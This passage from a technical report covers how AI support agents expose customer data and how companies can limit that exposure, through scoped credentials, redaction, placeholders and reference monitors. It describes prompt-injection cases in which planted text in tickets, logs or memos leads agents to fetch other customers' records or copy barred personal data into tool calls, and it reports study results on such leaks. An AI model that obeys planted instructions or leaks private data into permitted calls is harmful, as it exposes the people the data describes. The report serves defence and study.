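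If the company stores the database password as a Secret in the tool servers' namespace, anyone whose cluster role lets them read that Secret can log in to the database directly. A mistake in cluster RBAC can therefore expose every record in the database.

### Working out what the agent can read

Let *T* be the set of tools that the agent may call. For each tool *t*, let *A*ₜ be the data that its permitted arguments can request, and *C*ₜ the data that its server's credentials allow. The agent can then read

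*R* = ⋃ (*A*ₜ ∩ *C*ₜ), over every tool *t* in *T*.

Through each tool, an agent can read only the data that it can request and that the credential allows. In total, it can read the data available to it through all of its tools combined.

The credential matters a lot in the customer lookup because the company has 10,000 customers and the employee responsible for the ticket looks after 400 of them.

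| Set-up | Records the arguments can request | Records the credential allows | Records the agent can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential, any customer number | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Shared credential, with a gateway rule that fixes the customer number to the ticket's | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| The employee's own rights | 10,000 | 400 | 400 |
| A credential issued for the ticket | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

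The gateway rule and the ticket credential each limit the agent to reading one record. But if the agent bypasses the gateway, the shared credential still lets it read all 10,000, whereas the ticket credential's limit applies whichever way the request arrives.

Narrowing the lookup doesn't limit what the agent can read through its other tools. If the day's export log mentions 600 customers, an agent with a ticket credential can read one full record and scattered lines about 600 people. Kubernetes roles can't filter the log by customer number, so the company would have to do that in the tool server. The trick with the deployment tool shows that one tool can also add to what another reads, by putting a password in the log.

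A company can also vary *T* during a task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes agents that write a plan before reading any outside text and then receive, at each step, only the tool that the step needs. In its example, an agent calculates a cost and then emails the result. The agent has no email tool during the calculation, so it cannot carry out an injected instruction to send a message at that point. In the paper, a role is a more lasting limit that sets what the agent may ever do.

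For the support agent, this would mean that a planted paragraph in the export log could not trigger a customer lookup, because the agent would no longer have the lookup tool. But the total data the agent can access over the whole task stays the same, since its context keeps the results of earlier steps. If the agent also keeps a memory between tickets, that memory may still contain details about yesterday's customers, and the database's roles do not apply to it.

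### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the underlying problem in 1988, in *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing file. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file gave its name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing data. Nothing in the request separated the user's authority from the compiler's.

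A tool server with a shared credential has the same problem as the compiler. An employee who looks after 400 of a company's 10,000 customers can ask the support agent about any of the others, and the database will return the record because the tool server is allowed to read it. The employee does not need to deceive the model, and a rule that allows the lookup tool without further conditions would let the call through.

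The planted paragraph in a customer's ticket is a different case, because the customer is steering the agent. If the company limits the agent to the employee's rights, the employee can no longer reach the other 9,600 records through it. But the customer can reach up to 400, because the injected instruction runs with the employee's authority. To prevent this, the company has to limit the agent to the rights of whoever might be giving the instructions, which for a ticket from a stranger means one record.

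### Three ways to lend the agent narrower rights

In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway exchanges the employee's token for a narrower one issued by a token service. The standard for this step, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. A delegation token names the employee as its subject and the agent as the actor, so the tool server can tell them apart. With an impersonation token, the agent's requests look exactly like the employee's own, so a company that wants to know later who did what needs delegation.

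This takes more work than installing a token service, because every tool server has to check both identities and all of them must use the same format. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards do not represent delegation consistently across the common kinds of token. The paper proposes a shared format, but is an individual draft that expires on 1 November 2026. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members build identity systems, likewise told NIST, the US standards agency, that agents need fine-grained decisions from access systems that are still maturing.

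Kubernetes has its own mechanism for requests to the API server, described in *User Impersonation*. The log tool server sends its own token plus a header with the employee's name. The API server checks that the tool server may act as that employee, then applies the employee's rights to the request. Although this is called impersonation, the audit log records both the tool server's account and the employee, which is the trail that delegation should leave under the token standard.

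Under an older form of this permission, a tool server that may act as an engineer can do everything the engineer can. If the rule does not list permitted users and groups, the tool server can also claim membership of `system:masters`, the group with unrestricted access. Kubernetes 1.36 enables a narrower beta form by default, which requires one permission for the identity and another for the action. The log tool server could then be limited to reading logs in `exports` when it acts as an employee. But if the narrower check fails, the API server falls back to the old permission, so an administrator has to remove any old grant for the restriction to work.

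The support company has a more basic difficulty, because support staff usually have no rights in the cluster. An agent acting as one of them could not read any logs unless the company first let its support staff read them too.

A credential issued for the ticket avoids this because it isn't tied to the employee. When the ticket arrives, an issuing service creates a credential that gives access to one customer's record for a few minutes, and the database enforces the limit with a row policy. The issuing service has to take the customer number from the ticketing system and not from the agent, as in the gateway rule on customer numbers. This approach requires engineering work and blocks some requests, for instance when a customer asks about an invoice that went to its parent company. A person then has to extend the credential.

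Access tokens need a narrow scope even when they expire quickly. At ten records a second, an agent with a ten-minute token for the whole database could read 6,000 records. NIST says that organisations can already issue tightly scoped tokens that only one service will accept, but that moving to modern protocols does not by itself fix overly broad access. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft. However, an agent misled by a planted instruction can misuse the token it already has.

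| Credential behind the read | Limit on the read | Cost | Who appears in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | Whatever the tool server may read | None beyond the initial set-up | The tool server, whoever asked |
| Exchanged token (delegation) | What both the employee and the agent may read | A token service, and tool servers that check both identities | The employee and the agent |
| Kubernetes impersonation | What the employee may read in the cluster | Cluster rights for staff, and a list of the identities the tool server may use | The tool server's account and the employee |
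| Ticket credential | One customer's record | An issuing service, and a database that enforces the limit | The ticket, if the issuer puts its number in the credential |

None of these logs records who gave the instruction. If a planted paragraph leads the agent to look up another of the employee's 400 customers, the log under token exchange contains the employee, the agent and a permitted read. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners give a similar warning in guidance reported by Enterprise Security Tech, which says that a compromised agent with too many permissions can approve payments or leak data while its audit log entries look legitimate.

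### Roles that limit arguments

Ordinary roles control access only by the type of object or the name of the operation. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer-grained system at Microsoft, where more than 20 agents help operate the company's data centre networks. The system checks each call at five levels: security group membership, the tool, the function within the tool, the parameter values, and the circumstances, such as whether an incident is open. An agent can do only what the rights of the employee who delegated the task, the agent's own role and the circumstances all allow.

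Malik and colleagues consider the parameter level essential because an agent that can query any device could map the entire network. The support agent's unrestricted lookup of customer numbers has the same flaw. Most refusals in the system came at the parameter level.

A parameter rule that lists allowed values is safer than one that lists forbidden values. One of the paper's sample roles refuses any environment whose name matches `prod-.*`, but an environment called `production-eu` would pass because no hyphen follows "prod". Another sample role lists the data centres that an agent may use, so a forgotten or oddly named data centre causes a refusal instead of a leak. Fixed patterns can restrict the support agent to customers in one region, but not to the customer on the current ticket, because that customer changes with each ticket. That restriction requires a check on the circumstances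 of the request, or a credential issued for the ticket.

Over eight months in production, the system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges, and it recorded no unauthorised writes. The checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, or one or two of the 450 agent operations a day. The count of attempts excludes any the system failed to detect. The lack of recorded unauthorised writes is also due in large part to the design, because agents may not write to the core platform or to network devices and instead hand such changes to fixed, reviewed workflows. Malik and colleagues do not report how much data the agents read or whether any of it leaked, so the results support using the system to prevent harmful changes but provide little evidence that it protects confidentiality.

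They report that agents regularly tried to call tools outside their scope, which they attribute to hallucinated abilities. Unneeded permissions are therefore a risk even when nobody is attacking. The system also requires the delegating employee to have an active session, which causes problems when an incident happens at night. The support company would have the same problem with a ticket that arrives at 3 a.m., unless it used ticket credentials.

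### How broad agents' permissions are

Few organisations appear to limit their agents this tightly. NHIMG, which publishes on machine and AI identities, cites a 2026 survey in which 70% of organisations said they give AI systems more access than they would give a person doing the same job. These self-reports indicate that the practice is common but don't measure how much data the extra access exposes.

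CISA and its partners recommend giving each agent a separate identity with narrow rights and keeping a register of all active agents. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which NIST published in October, sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for a record of actions that the agent cannot alter. To guard against a confused deputy, NIST calls for a combination of delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent's own reasoning, and access decisions that do not depend on a model's judgement. Token exchange alone would provide only some of these measures.

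The tenets are a starting point, and NIST concedes that current standards and products do not fully satisfy all of them. They follow *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, that drew more than 600 responses. Its open questions included how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can predict, and what to do about data an agent gathers from several sources. Roles cannot settle the last question, because each role applies to one source at a time.

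### Read-only access

Read-only access does little to protect confidential data, because reading the data is enough to disclose it. A read-only agent with a shared database credential can still send all 10,000 customer records to the model endpoint. Administrators often treat read-only access as the safe setting. Podala Narasimha makes `get`, `list` and `watch` the default for agents, and Malik and colleagues start theirs with read access. This is sensible where the main danger is a damaged cluster or a misconfigured network.

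A database role determines whether an agent may read a record, but has no effect on the copy once the database returns it. The support agent uses a ticket credential to read one customer's address and payment status, as the company intended. The database doesn't check what happens next, when the agent program adds the record to the context and sends it to an outside provider, and the agent writes a note that the customer's colleagues may be able to see.

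## What the model processes before later controls act

Once the agent program has sent a customer's record to the model endpoint, the provider has a copy. Later controls can stop the support agent from acting on the record, but they can't take back the copy.

### One record in four requests

The customer's record first appeared in the third of the export ticket's six requests, and the agent program sent it again in each of the other three. In general, a record that first appears in request *k* of *N* reaches the provider *N* − *k* + 1 times. If the company strips the record from the history before sending request *j*, it has already sent *j* − *k* copies.

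| Stage | New holder of the record | Controls that can still act | Controls that are too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for the record | None | Tool permissions on the lookup; the database's access rules | None |
| The database returns the row | The tool server | Redaction by the tool server | The database's access rules |
| The tool server returns its result | The agent program | Placeholders, inserted by the agent program or by a proxy in front of the model endpoint | Redaction by the tool server |
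| The agent program sends request 3 | The provider | Limits on what the provider keeps | Every form of redaction, for this copy |
| The model proposes the note | None, unless the note goes out | Tool permissions; approval by a person | Everything that protects the record from the provider |
| The task ends | Logs and agent memory | Deletion | Everything that checks live calls |

Network policy could stop request 3 only by blocking the model endpoint altogether, and admission control has no part in any of these stages.

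Refusing a call late in the task can send the model provider another copy of sensitive data. Suppose the planted paragraph has led the agent to fetch another customer's record, and the gateway refuses the call that would publish it in a note. The provider already received the record in the request that produced the note. The agent program then adds the refusal to the history and sends the full history back to the model, so the provider receives the record a second time. To prevent this, the company has to end the session and discard the history as well as refuse the call.

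Podala Narasimha lists the model endpoint among the risks his architecture leaves open. The agent has to reach the endpoint, so any sensitive data in the context goes to the provider by design. He says the remaining safeguards are contracts, rules on where the provider may process data, and keeping sensitive data out of the context.

### Copies that outlast the task

The provider's systems and terms determine what happens to the text after the model answers. Xia and Park (2026) point out in *SlotGuard* that a provider may retain, log or cache requests even if it does not train models on them. A promise to keep no logs may not cover the caches a provider uses to avoid recomputing the repeated part of an agent's requests, so the company has to ask about both.

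Stored text can leak through an ordinary bug, as in 2023, when one in ChatGPT let some users see titles from other people's chat histories. Consumer services may also train on conversations unless the user opts out, so a customer record that an employee pastes into a personal account could become training data.

The company also makes copies. The agent program stores the conversation, the gateway may log whole requests and responses, and an agent with a memory may save details of one ticket for use in the next. For agent memory, Podala Narasimha recommends recording the source of every entry, giving each agent and each customer organisation a separate store, and being able to roll the store back to an earlier point. He proposes the rollback to undo poisoned entries. It would also remove a record that should never have been saved, but only from the memory, not from the logs.

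From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) deployed agents to check the identity of credit applicants, and in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* they describe a way to log without storing everything twice. Their log keeps a hash of each tool call's input and output. An auditor who has the original data can confirm that it matches, and a thief who has only the log learns much less. Plain hashes of short values, such as phone numbers, are weak because someone can hash every possible value and compare. A keyed hash, which requires a secret to compute, avoids this.

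### Disclosure, influence and display

A record in the context can cause harm in three ways, and each calls for different controls.

Request 3 discloses data to the provider as soon as it arrives, whatever the model answers, and that disclosure alone can break the law. Guda and colleagues give the example of a system that sends an EU resident's unredacted financial data to a model endpoint outside the European Economic Area without the required transfer safeguards. How much a disclosure matters also depends on what the provider already holds. If the support company keeps its customer database with the same cloud company that runs the model, a request creates new logs and caches but does not expose the data to a new recipient.

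Influence on later outputs is harder to detect. After the agent reads that a customer is two months behind on payments, it may write a colder note or move the export fault down the queue without mentioning payments. A filter that searches the note for the customer's data would find nothing. The influence can continue after the record is gone, through a summary that replaces a long history or an entry in the agent's memory.

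Display means that the record reaches a person who has no right to it. The customer's colleagues might read it in the case notes, or an employee might receive it in an answer. Formal permissions are a poor guide to who should see a record because companies often grant more access than they intended. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes this problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, and security experts say the problem is how much that is.

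If the support company ran the model on its own machines, it would not disclose the record to an outside provider. The other two harms would be unchanged. The company would also have to protect the prompts from its own staff, since administrators of the model servers could read them in the logs without being authorized to access the customer database.

### The Copilot fault of January 2026

Microsoft sells a control meant to act before any of these harms. An administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to stop Copilot from processing emails or files with a certain label, such as "Confidential". In early 2026, these rules failed for some emails.

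According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a code error let Copilot Chat use labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Emails in other folders do not appear to have been affected. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February, and by 10 February it was rolling out a fix. The fault therefore lasted at least 20 days after the first reports, and Office365ITPros asked whether it had always existed or arrived with a later change.

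Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). It said that its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. NHS England, whose IT support dashboard carried a notice about the fault, told the BBC that processed emails stayed with their authors and that no patient data was exposed (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*).

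Microsoft's reply addresses what Copilot showed users, and it is plausible on that point because the emails were the user's own. Disclosure was also limited, since Microsoft already stored the emails. But the rule existed to keep labelled text out of the model, and Copilot processed that text anyway, so Microsoft's statement that its policies stayed intact is true only of the settings. An employee who asked for a project summary to send round the department could have received sentences drawn from a confidential draft, with no indication of their source.

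The failure was also hard to notice, because a summary that includes forbidden material looks like any other summary. Office365ITPros tested the rule by sending a message labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. By then the fix had arrived, and Copilot answered that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. The support company could test its redaction the same way, by adding an invented customer with an unmistakable name to the database, having the agent handle a ticket from that customer, and searching the requests to the model endpoint for the name.

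### What Microsoft's rules now exclude

The fault concerned emails that the rule covered. Other material falls outside it or under separate settings:

- The rule applies to emails sent on or after 1 January 2025, but not to calendar invitations, according to Microsoft's documentation. The titles of excluded items can still appear among an answer's citations, and a changed rule can take up to four hours to apply.
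- For files, the rule at first covered only those in Microsoft's own cloud storage. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) reproduces a Microsoft notice that extends it to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere, including on an employee's laptop, with the rollout due to finish by the end of June 2026. Copilot used to look up a file's label through its cloud address, and now the Office program supplies the label.
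- Files that a user uploads with a question escape the rule. Microsoft says that its DLP checks only the text the user types. A separate rule, in preview, can make Copilot refuse a typed prompt that contains, for example, a card number.
- Emails from outside the organisation have a setting of their own. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, reports that since August 2026 administrators can stop Copilot from drawing on them. This is a defence against influence from strangers, and it is off by default.
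- Sensitive files and emails that nobody has labelled are still to come. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date for a rule covering Cowork, an agent in the Copilot family.

In October 2026, *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) still listed citations and uploaded files among the leaks. It also compares the rule with encryption. If a label encrypts a file without granting the right to extract its text, Copilot can't summarise the file, but people can't copy from it either. With Double Key Encryption, the company holds one of two keys, so Microsoft cannot open the file alone.

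If software skips an exclusion rule, as it did in January 2026, the model reads the text. Encryption still protects a file when software skips a check, as long as the software doesn't have the key. But encryption strong enough to keep out the provider also keeps out the provider's model.

### Leaving the record where it is

The support agent didn't need the customer's record to fix the export fault, because the logs alone explained it, but it looked up the customer before reading them. If the company had offered the lookup tool only on tickets about billing or contracts, the record would have stayed in the database and none of the four copies would have been made. This restriction takes almost no work to add and can't miss a value the way a filter can. But it depends on someone sorting the tickets correctly, and a message that complains about both exports and an invoice belongs to both groups.

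When the agent does need something from the record, the tool can return less than the whole record. A lookup that returns the whole row is the easiest to write, but a narrower tool could return only "paid", "due" or "overdue", which is enough for most billing questions and contains no address or contract terms.

Code can also do the whole job and return only the outcome to the model. To send a payment reminder, for example, the agent would call a tool with the ticket number. The tool server would find the customer's email address, fill in a template, send the message and return the word "sent", so the model would never receive the address.

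To answer a question that nobody foresaw, the model can write a short program that runs where the data is stored. Suppose an engineer asks how many of the 600 customers in the export log are on the old contract. The program could compare the log with the database and return the number 37, without sending the 600 records to the model. The company has to restrict what such a program may return, because a misled agent could write one that prints every row. Even a single number can reveal sensitive data, since a misled agent could ask how many customers with a given customer number are overdue and learn that customer's payment status.

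Podala Narasimha's architecture, which follows a research design called CaMeL, uses a separate reading agent. That agent is also a language model, so if it runs at the same provider, the provider still receives everything it reads.

### Redaction at the tool server

Podala Narasimha redacts keys, tokens and personal data in the tools that return logs and events, before anything reaches the agent. The support agent's pod then never holds the original values, so an attacker who takes over the agent program can't find them there.

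Redaction is easy for the customer record because the phone number is always in the same column, which the tool server can drop. Logs are harder to redact because any line can contain anything. Xia and Park found an example in their own agent logs. A debugging command listed the running programs, and one program's command line contained a live key for Azure OpenAI, a hosted model service. The key was inside a shell expression that supplies a fallback value for a missing setting. Scanners that look for a plain assignment or one vendor's key format easily miss keys written this way. The agent program added the listing to the history and sent the key with every later request.

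Xia and Park tested rules for spotting sensitive file names, such as the name of a document about a named employee's dismissal, on a set of 30. The rules raised no false alarms but caught only 40% of the sensitive names. With a small language model running locally, the system caught all of them but also flagged some harmless names. The local model took about three quarters of a second per pass, which is fast enough for a support agent. Thirty file names are too few to tell how well the system would do on a company's logs.

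### Placeholders that the company can reverse

If software deletes a value, the agent can't use it later, for example to open a file whose path it has just read. Software can instead replace the value with a reversible placeholder before the text goes to the model, record the pair in a table, and restore the real value when the model uses the placeholder in a tool call.

SlotGuard, which Xia and Park presented in July 2026, does this inside the agent program. It treats two kinds of value differently.

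Labelled placeholders replace paths, email addresses, host names and similar values while preserving their shape. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The new path still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder, but it hides the names of the user, the company and Bob. Each placeholder is based on a keyed hash of the value and its type. The key changes every session, so the provider can't match these identifiers across sessions.

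SlotGuard replaces passwords and keys with realistic fakes. It draws each fake at random from all strings that share certain features with the secret, such as its length, its prefix and the characters it uses. The fake therefore reveals only those features, although the surrounding text may give other clues. A label such as API_KEY would hide the secret equally well, but the model might conclude that the key is missing or write a command that no longer works.

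SlotGuard also keeps a graph that links each protected value to its later appearances, including fragments and simple variations. When the model outputs a tool call, the agent program checks that each slot exists and has the right type, then inserts the real value. It rejects slots the model made up.

To test for leaks, Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 synthetic sessions. With ordinary typed placeholders, the provider could recover 23.5% of them, all of which had appeared in pieces. SlotGuard did no better without its graph, but with the graph it leaked none. In a separate set of 30 sessions, it removed all 20,814 sensitive characters from 9,229 paths.

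Xia and Park then gave four models 200 short tasks on software projects and measured how often each succeeded.

| Model | No protection | Generic redaction | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

The 2.5% figure shows how harmful careless redaction can be, but it probably overstates the harm for a support agent. Coding tasks depend on exact paths, and nobody can recover a path from a generic label, so the agent almost inevitably fails. A support agent can diagnose an export fault without knowing the customer's phone number.

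The leak figures also come from favourable conditions. Xia and Park created the sessions and planted the secrets themselves, so they knew what to look for. They did not test SlotGuard on real company data or against commercial scanners, and they did not have a capable attacker try to reconstruct values from the remaining text. They also report that SlotGuard missed a path to a private key in the administrator's home directory. The result shows that a company can hide values without crippling the agent, but SlotGuard might still leave secrets in a company's own logs.

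SlotGuard keeps its table of real values inside the agent program, so it has the same weakness as AgentGuard's checks. The support company would do better to keep the table in the tool servers' namespace. A placeholder also protects a value only until a tool call uses it. If a misled agent writes `[PHONE_1]` in a case note, the software will replace it with the real phone number. Xia and Park state that SlotGuard cannot stop a prompt injection from sending data out.

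### An identity check that sends only redacted fields

In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, agents decide whether a credit applicant passes an identity check, but the model never receives the applicant's documents. One program extracts only the fields that the identity check requires. A second removes personal data from those fields or replaces it with tokens, and drops any remaining free text. If the result still fails a boundary check, the case goes to a person. The table that connects tokens to people stays inside the lender's controlled environment.

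This protects the applicant's data from the provider. It also limits prompt injection, because a sentence hidden in a scanned letter never reaches the model, although a crafted value in one of the extracted fields still can.

Roughly four in five cases finished the same day without human involvement. The rest went to human reviewers, who took up to a week. At the earlier process's volume of about 100 cases a day, reviewers would receive about 20 a day. The median case had previously taken two to three days.

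Redaction explains only some of the one in five cases. Some needed information that the extraction step had not been set up to collect, and the agent could not ask for the full document. Guda and colleagues do not say how many, and they ran no comparison with a version that sent whole documents, so the figure is an upper limit on the effect of redaction in this deployment, not a measurement of it. They also report no test of whether personal data got past redaction. Their paper includes a formal proof that an audit can tell whether each case followed the rules, including the rule that no personal data reaches the model. But the audit has to recognise personal data to apply that rule, so it would also miss a name that the detector overlooks.

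This method suits an identity check, which needs the same few fields every time. Support tickets vary more. The company could use fixed fields for billing questions, where the agent needs a status and a date. For complaints that arrive as long stories, it would have to either let the agent read more text or have people do more of the work.

### Credentials attached outside the agent

Credentials are the easiest sensitive data to keep from the model, because the agent needs the access they provide but never needs to read them. In the support company's set-up, the tool servers hold the database password and the key for the customer-management service. An agent that runs code and calls web services directly needs another way to keep credentials from the model.

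Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* describes a way to add credentials to an agent's requests outside the sandbox where its code runs. The code sends a request without a token, for example to GitHub, and a handler intercepts it, adds the token and forwards it. Because most web traffic is encrypted, Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox. The sandbox trusts this authority, which lets the handler decrypt the request. Each sandbox can have a different credential, and a replaced credential takes effect on the next request.

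Having a proxy add passwords and keys to an agent's requests would have prevented the earlier leak, in which a coding assistant read all of a computer's environment variables, provided the passwords had been removed from those variables. It could also protect the model service key in Xia and Park's example. Agents often hold that kind of key themselves because they call the model directly, but a proxy can add it too.

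The agent can still use a credential it can't see. If a misled agent requests private code from GitHub, the handler will add the token and the code will enter the context. Credential injection also does nothing about a password that a developer has left in the export log by mistake. The agent receives that password as data, so the log tool has to remove it.

### Contracts, self-hosting and confidential computing

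For the agent to be useful, some of the record has to reach a model. The remaining choices are who runs the model and what they may keep.

A contract can forbid the provider to train on the company's requests, limit how long it stores them, and fix the region where it processes them. If the terms cover caches and abuse-monitoring logs as well as ordinary storage, this removes most of the exposure after the model answers. The provider still receives the same data, though. The company usually can't verify deletion, and a court can order the provider to preserve data it would otherwise delete. For ordinary customer records, many companies will reasonably accept these risks, as they already do with their email and database hosts.

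Podala Narasimha also recommends linking the cluster to the model endpoint through the private connections that the large cloud companies offer. These keep the traffic off the public internet and let administrators write tighter network rules, but the data still goes to the same recipient.

Self-hosting removes the outside provider, but the company then needs suitable hardware, staff to run it, and a model whose weights it can obtain, which rules out many of the strongest commercial models. This can reduce security as well as quality, since weaker models tend to follow planted instructions more often. The logs and caches still exist, and the company becomes responsible for deleting them.

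In confidential computing, the provider runs the model in a protected part of the machine whose memory the hardware encrypts, so neither the host's operating system nor the provider's administrators can read it. Before sending a request, the company's program asks for an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software running inside. If the company accepts that version of the software, the program encrypts the request so that only the protected software can decrypt it. The model processes the readable text inside the protected area, and the answer comes back encrypted.

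Running the model on confidential-computing hardware removes exposure to the provider's staff and to intruders on the host machine, whereas a contract can only forbid such access. But an attestation identifies the software without showing that it behaves well. If the approved version logs requests, the log will contain the customer's record, so someone has to inspect the code. The company also has to trust the hardware's maker. Researchers have broken several generations of this hardware, in some cases by tampering with the machine itself, which a provider is well placed to do.

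| Measure | Exposure it removes | Exposure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Contract on retention and training | Permitted storage and reuse after the answer | The provider receives the record; faults and intrusions |
| Private connection | The public internet on the way | Everything at the provider |
| Self-hosting | The outside provider | The company's own logs, caches and administrators |
| Confidential computing | The provider's staff and host system | Hardware flaws; logging by the protected software |

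All four measures concern disclosure. If the support company moved its model into protected hardware on its own premises, the model would still read that a customer is two months behind on payments and could mention it in a note that the customer's colleagues can open.

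## Sensitive data copied into permitted tool calls

An agent can leak data without breaking any access rule. Suppose the owner of a small firm fell behind on payments last year, when she was ill and her income halved. An accounts clerk typed the reason into the payment status field of her customer record. The owner now opens a ticket about failed exports. An AI support agent reads the ticket, her record and the logs, and finds the fault. It then writes in the customer-management service that the export service ran out of memory and that the customer pays reduced instalments after an illness that halved her income.

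Every check passes because the lookup used the right customer number, the credential covered that row, the agent is allowed to update the case, and the outside service is an approved destination. Yet even with no attacker involved, the company that hosts the service now holds health and income data it didn't need, and the owner's employees may be able to read the note.

### Purpose and recipient

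The agent has permission to read the record containing the remark and to write a note with the update tool, but neither permission determines whether this remark may go to this service for this purpose. A gateway's argument rules work on values with one right answer, such as a customer number, but a note is free text. Approving the destination doesn't help either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a company that permits outgoing email, where a misled agent can put sensitive data into a message that looks ordinary.

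Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its context. A flow has a sender, a recipient, a person the information is about, a type of information, and conditions under which sharing is acceptable. The flow was appropriate when the owner told the accounts team about her illness so that they could arrange instalments. When the agent copies her remark into a note about exports, the information and the person it is about stay the same, but the recipient and the purpose change.

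Free-text fields make this kind of leak easy, and they are common. Of 2,344 tool specifications in OpenAI's GPT ecosystem, 36.9% had at least one loosely defined field such as "notes" or "context", according to a count cited in *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026). Agents tend to put too much in such fields. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B on 20 everyday requests and found private data that the tool didn't need in 81% to 88% of the calls. When the user asked for an email requesting a day off, all three models told the manager about the user's anxiety and panic attacks. Explicit instructions to share less, with examples, reduced the rate to between 36% and 76%. These models are old, but Fu and Fu found similar behaviour in models from 2026.

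### The Claws study

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested what happens when text from an outsider also urges the agent to share sensitive data. In each session, a model received an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and had to draft the arguments of a tool call about a product offer. The test's policy barred all four values from that call. In most sessions, the model also received a memo, of a kind an outsider could have planted, that described the values as necessary for the task.

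The attack relies on the model treating the memo's claim that data is needed as permission to share it. The data is already in the context, and the tool has a field that fits it. The attacker doesn't need a malicious tool, and the agent still completes the user's task.

Dong and colleagues tested five models under six levels of pressure, from empty profile fields without a memo to a claimed override by a compliance lead, and four levels of written policy. They ran each combination once per model, for 120 sessions in total. The table shows how many of the six sessions for each model at each policy level had at least one barred value in the tool-call arguments.

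| Model | No visible policy | General rule to share little | Ban on the four values | Ban tied to purpose and recipient, ranked above any memo | All 24 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 (62.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 (45.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 (75.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 (45.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 (20.8%) |
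| All models | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 60 of 120 (50.0%) |

The fall from 66.7% to 26.7% is probably real, since the two confidence intervals don't overlap. But the strictest policy stopped all leaks from both DeepSeek models and made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that tested its policy on one model could therefore lose the protection by switching to another. When a model leaked, it usually leaked most of the profile, on average 3.25 of the four values.

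The ranking of the models is much weaker evidence. One session changes a cell's leak rate by almost 17 percentage points, and Haiku's low leak rate is partly an artefact of the test software, which could extract arguments from only 14 of Haiku's 24 replies and counted the other ten as sessions without a leak. Among the 14, the leak rate is 36%.

A monitor that reads only the agent's explanations would miss many of these leaks. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and a word-matching test found no talk in their replies of making an exception to the policy. Dong and colleagues also checked whether a barred income could influence a call without appearing in it. In 60 calls with three different incomes, the two models always chose the same product tier. This test found no hidden influence, but it covered only one task.

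The study used invented people and a single task, and the software captured each proposed call on the researchers' machine before any data could leave it. It shows that current models will write such calls under pressure, but it doesn't estimate how often deployed agents leak data.

### A monitor for purpose, recipient and field

Dong and colleagues also built a reference monitor, a program that checks every call before it runs. It relies only on information that the model cannot write. The tool's registration fixes the recipient and the permitted fields, the current task supplies the purpose, and each protected value carries a record of its source and permitted uses.

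The monitor searches every field of a proposed call for protected values and for results that registered software derived from them, such as a "premium" tier computed from an income. It blocks the call if the value isn't allowed for that purpose, recipient or field. In other settings it can remove the value, replace it or ask a person to approve the call. As in Podala Narasimha's gateway, the approval covers only that exact call.

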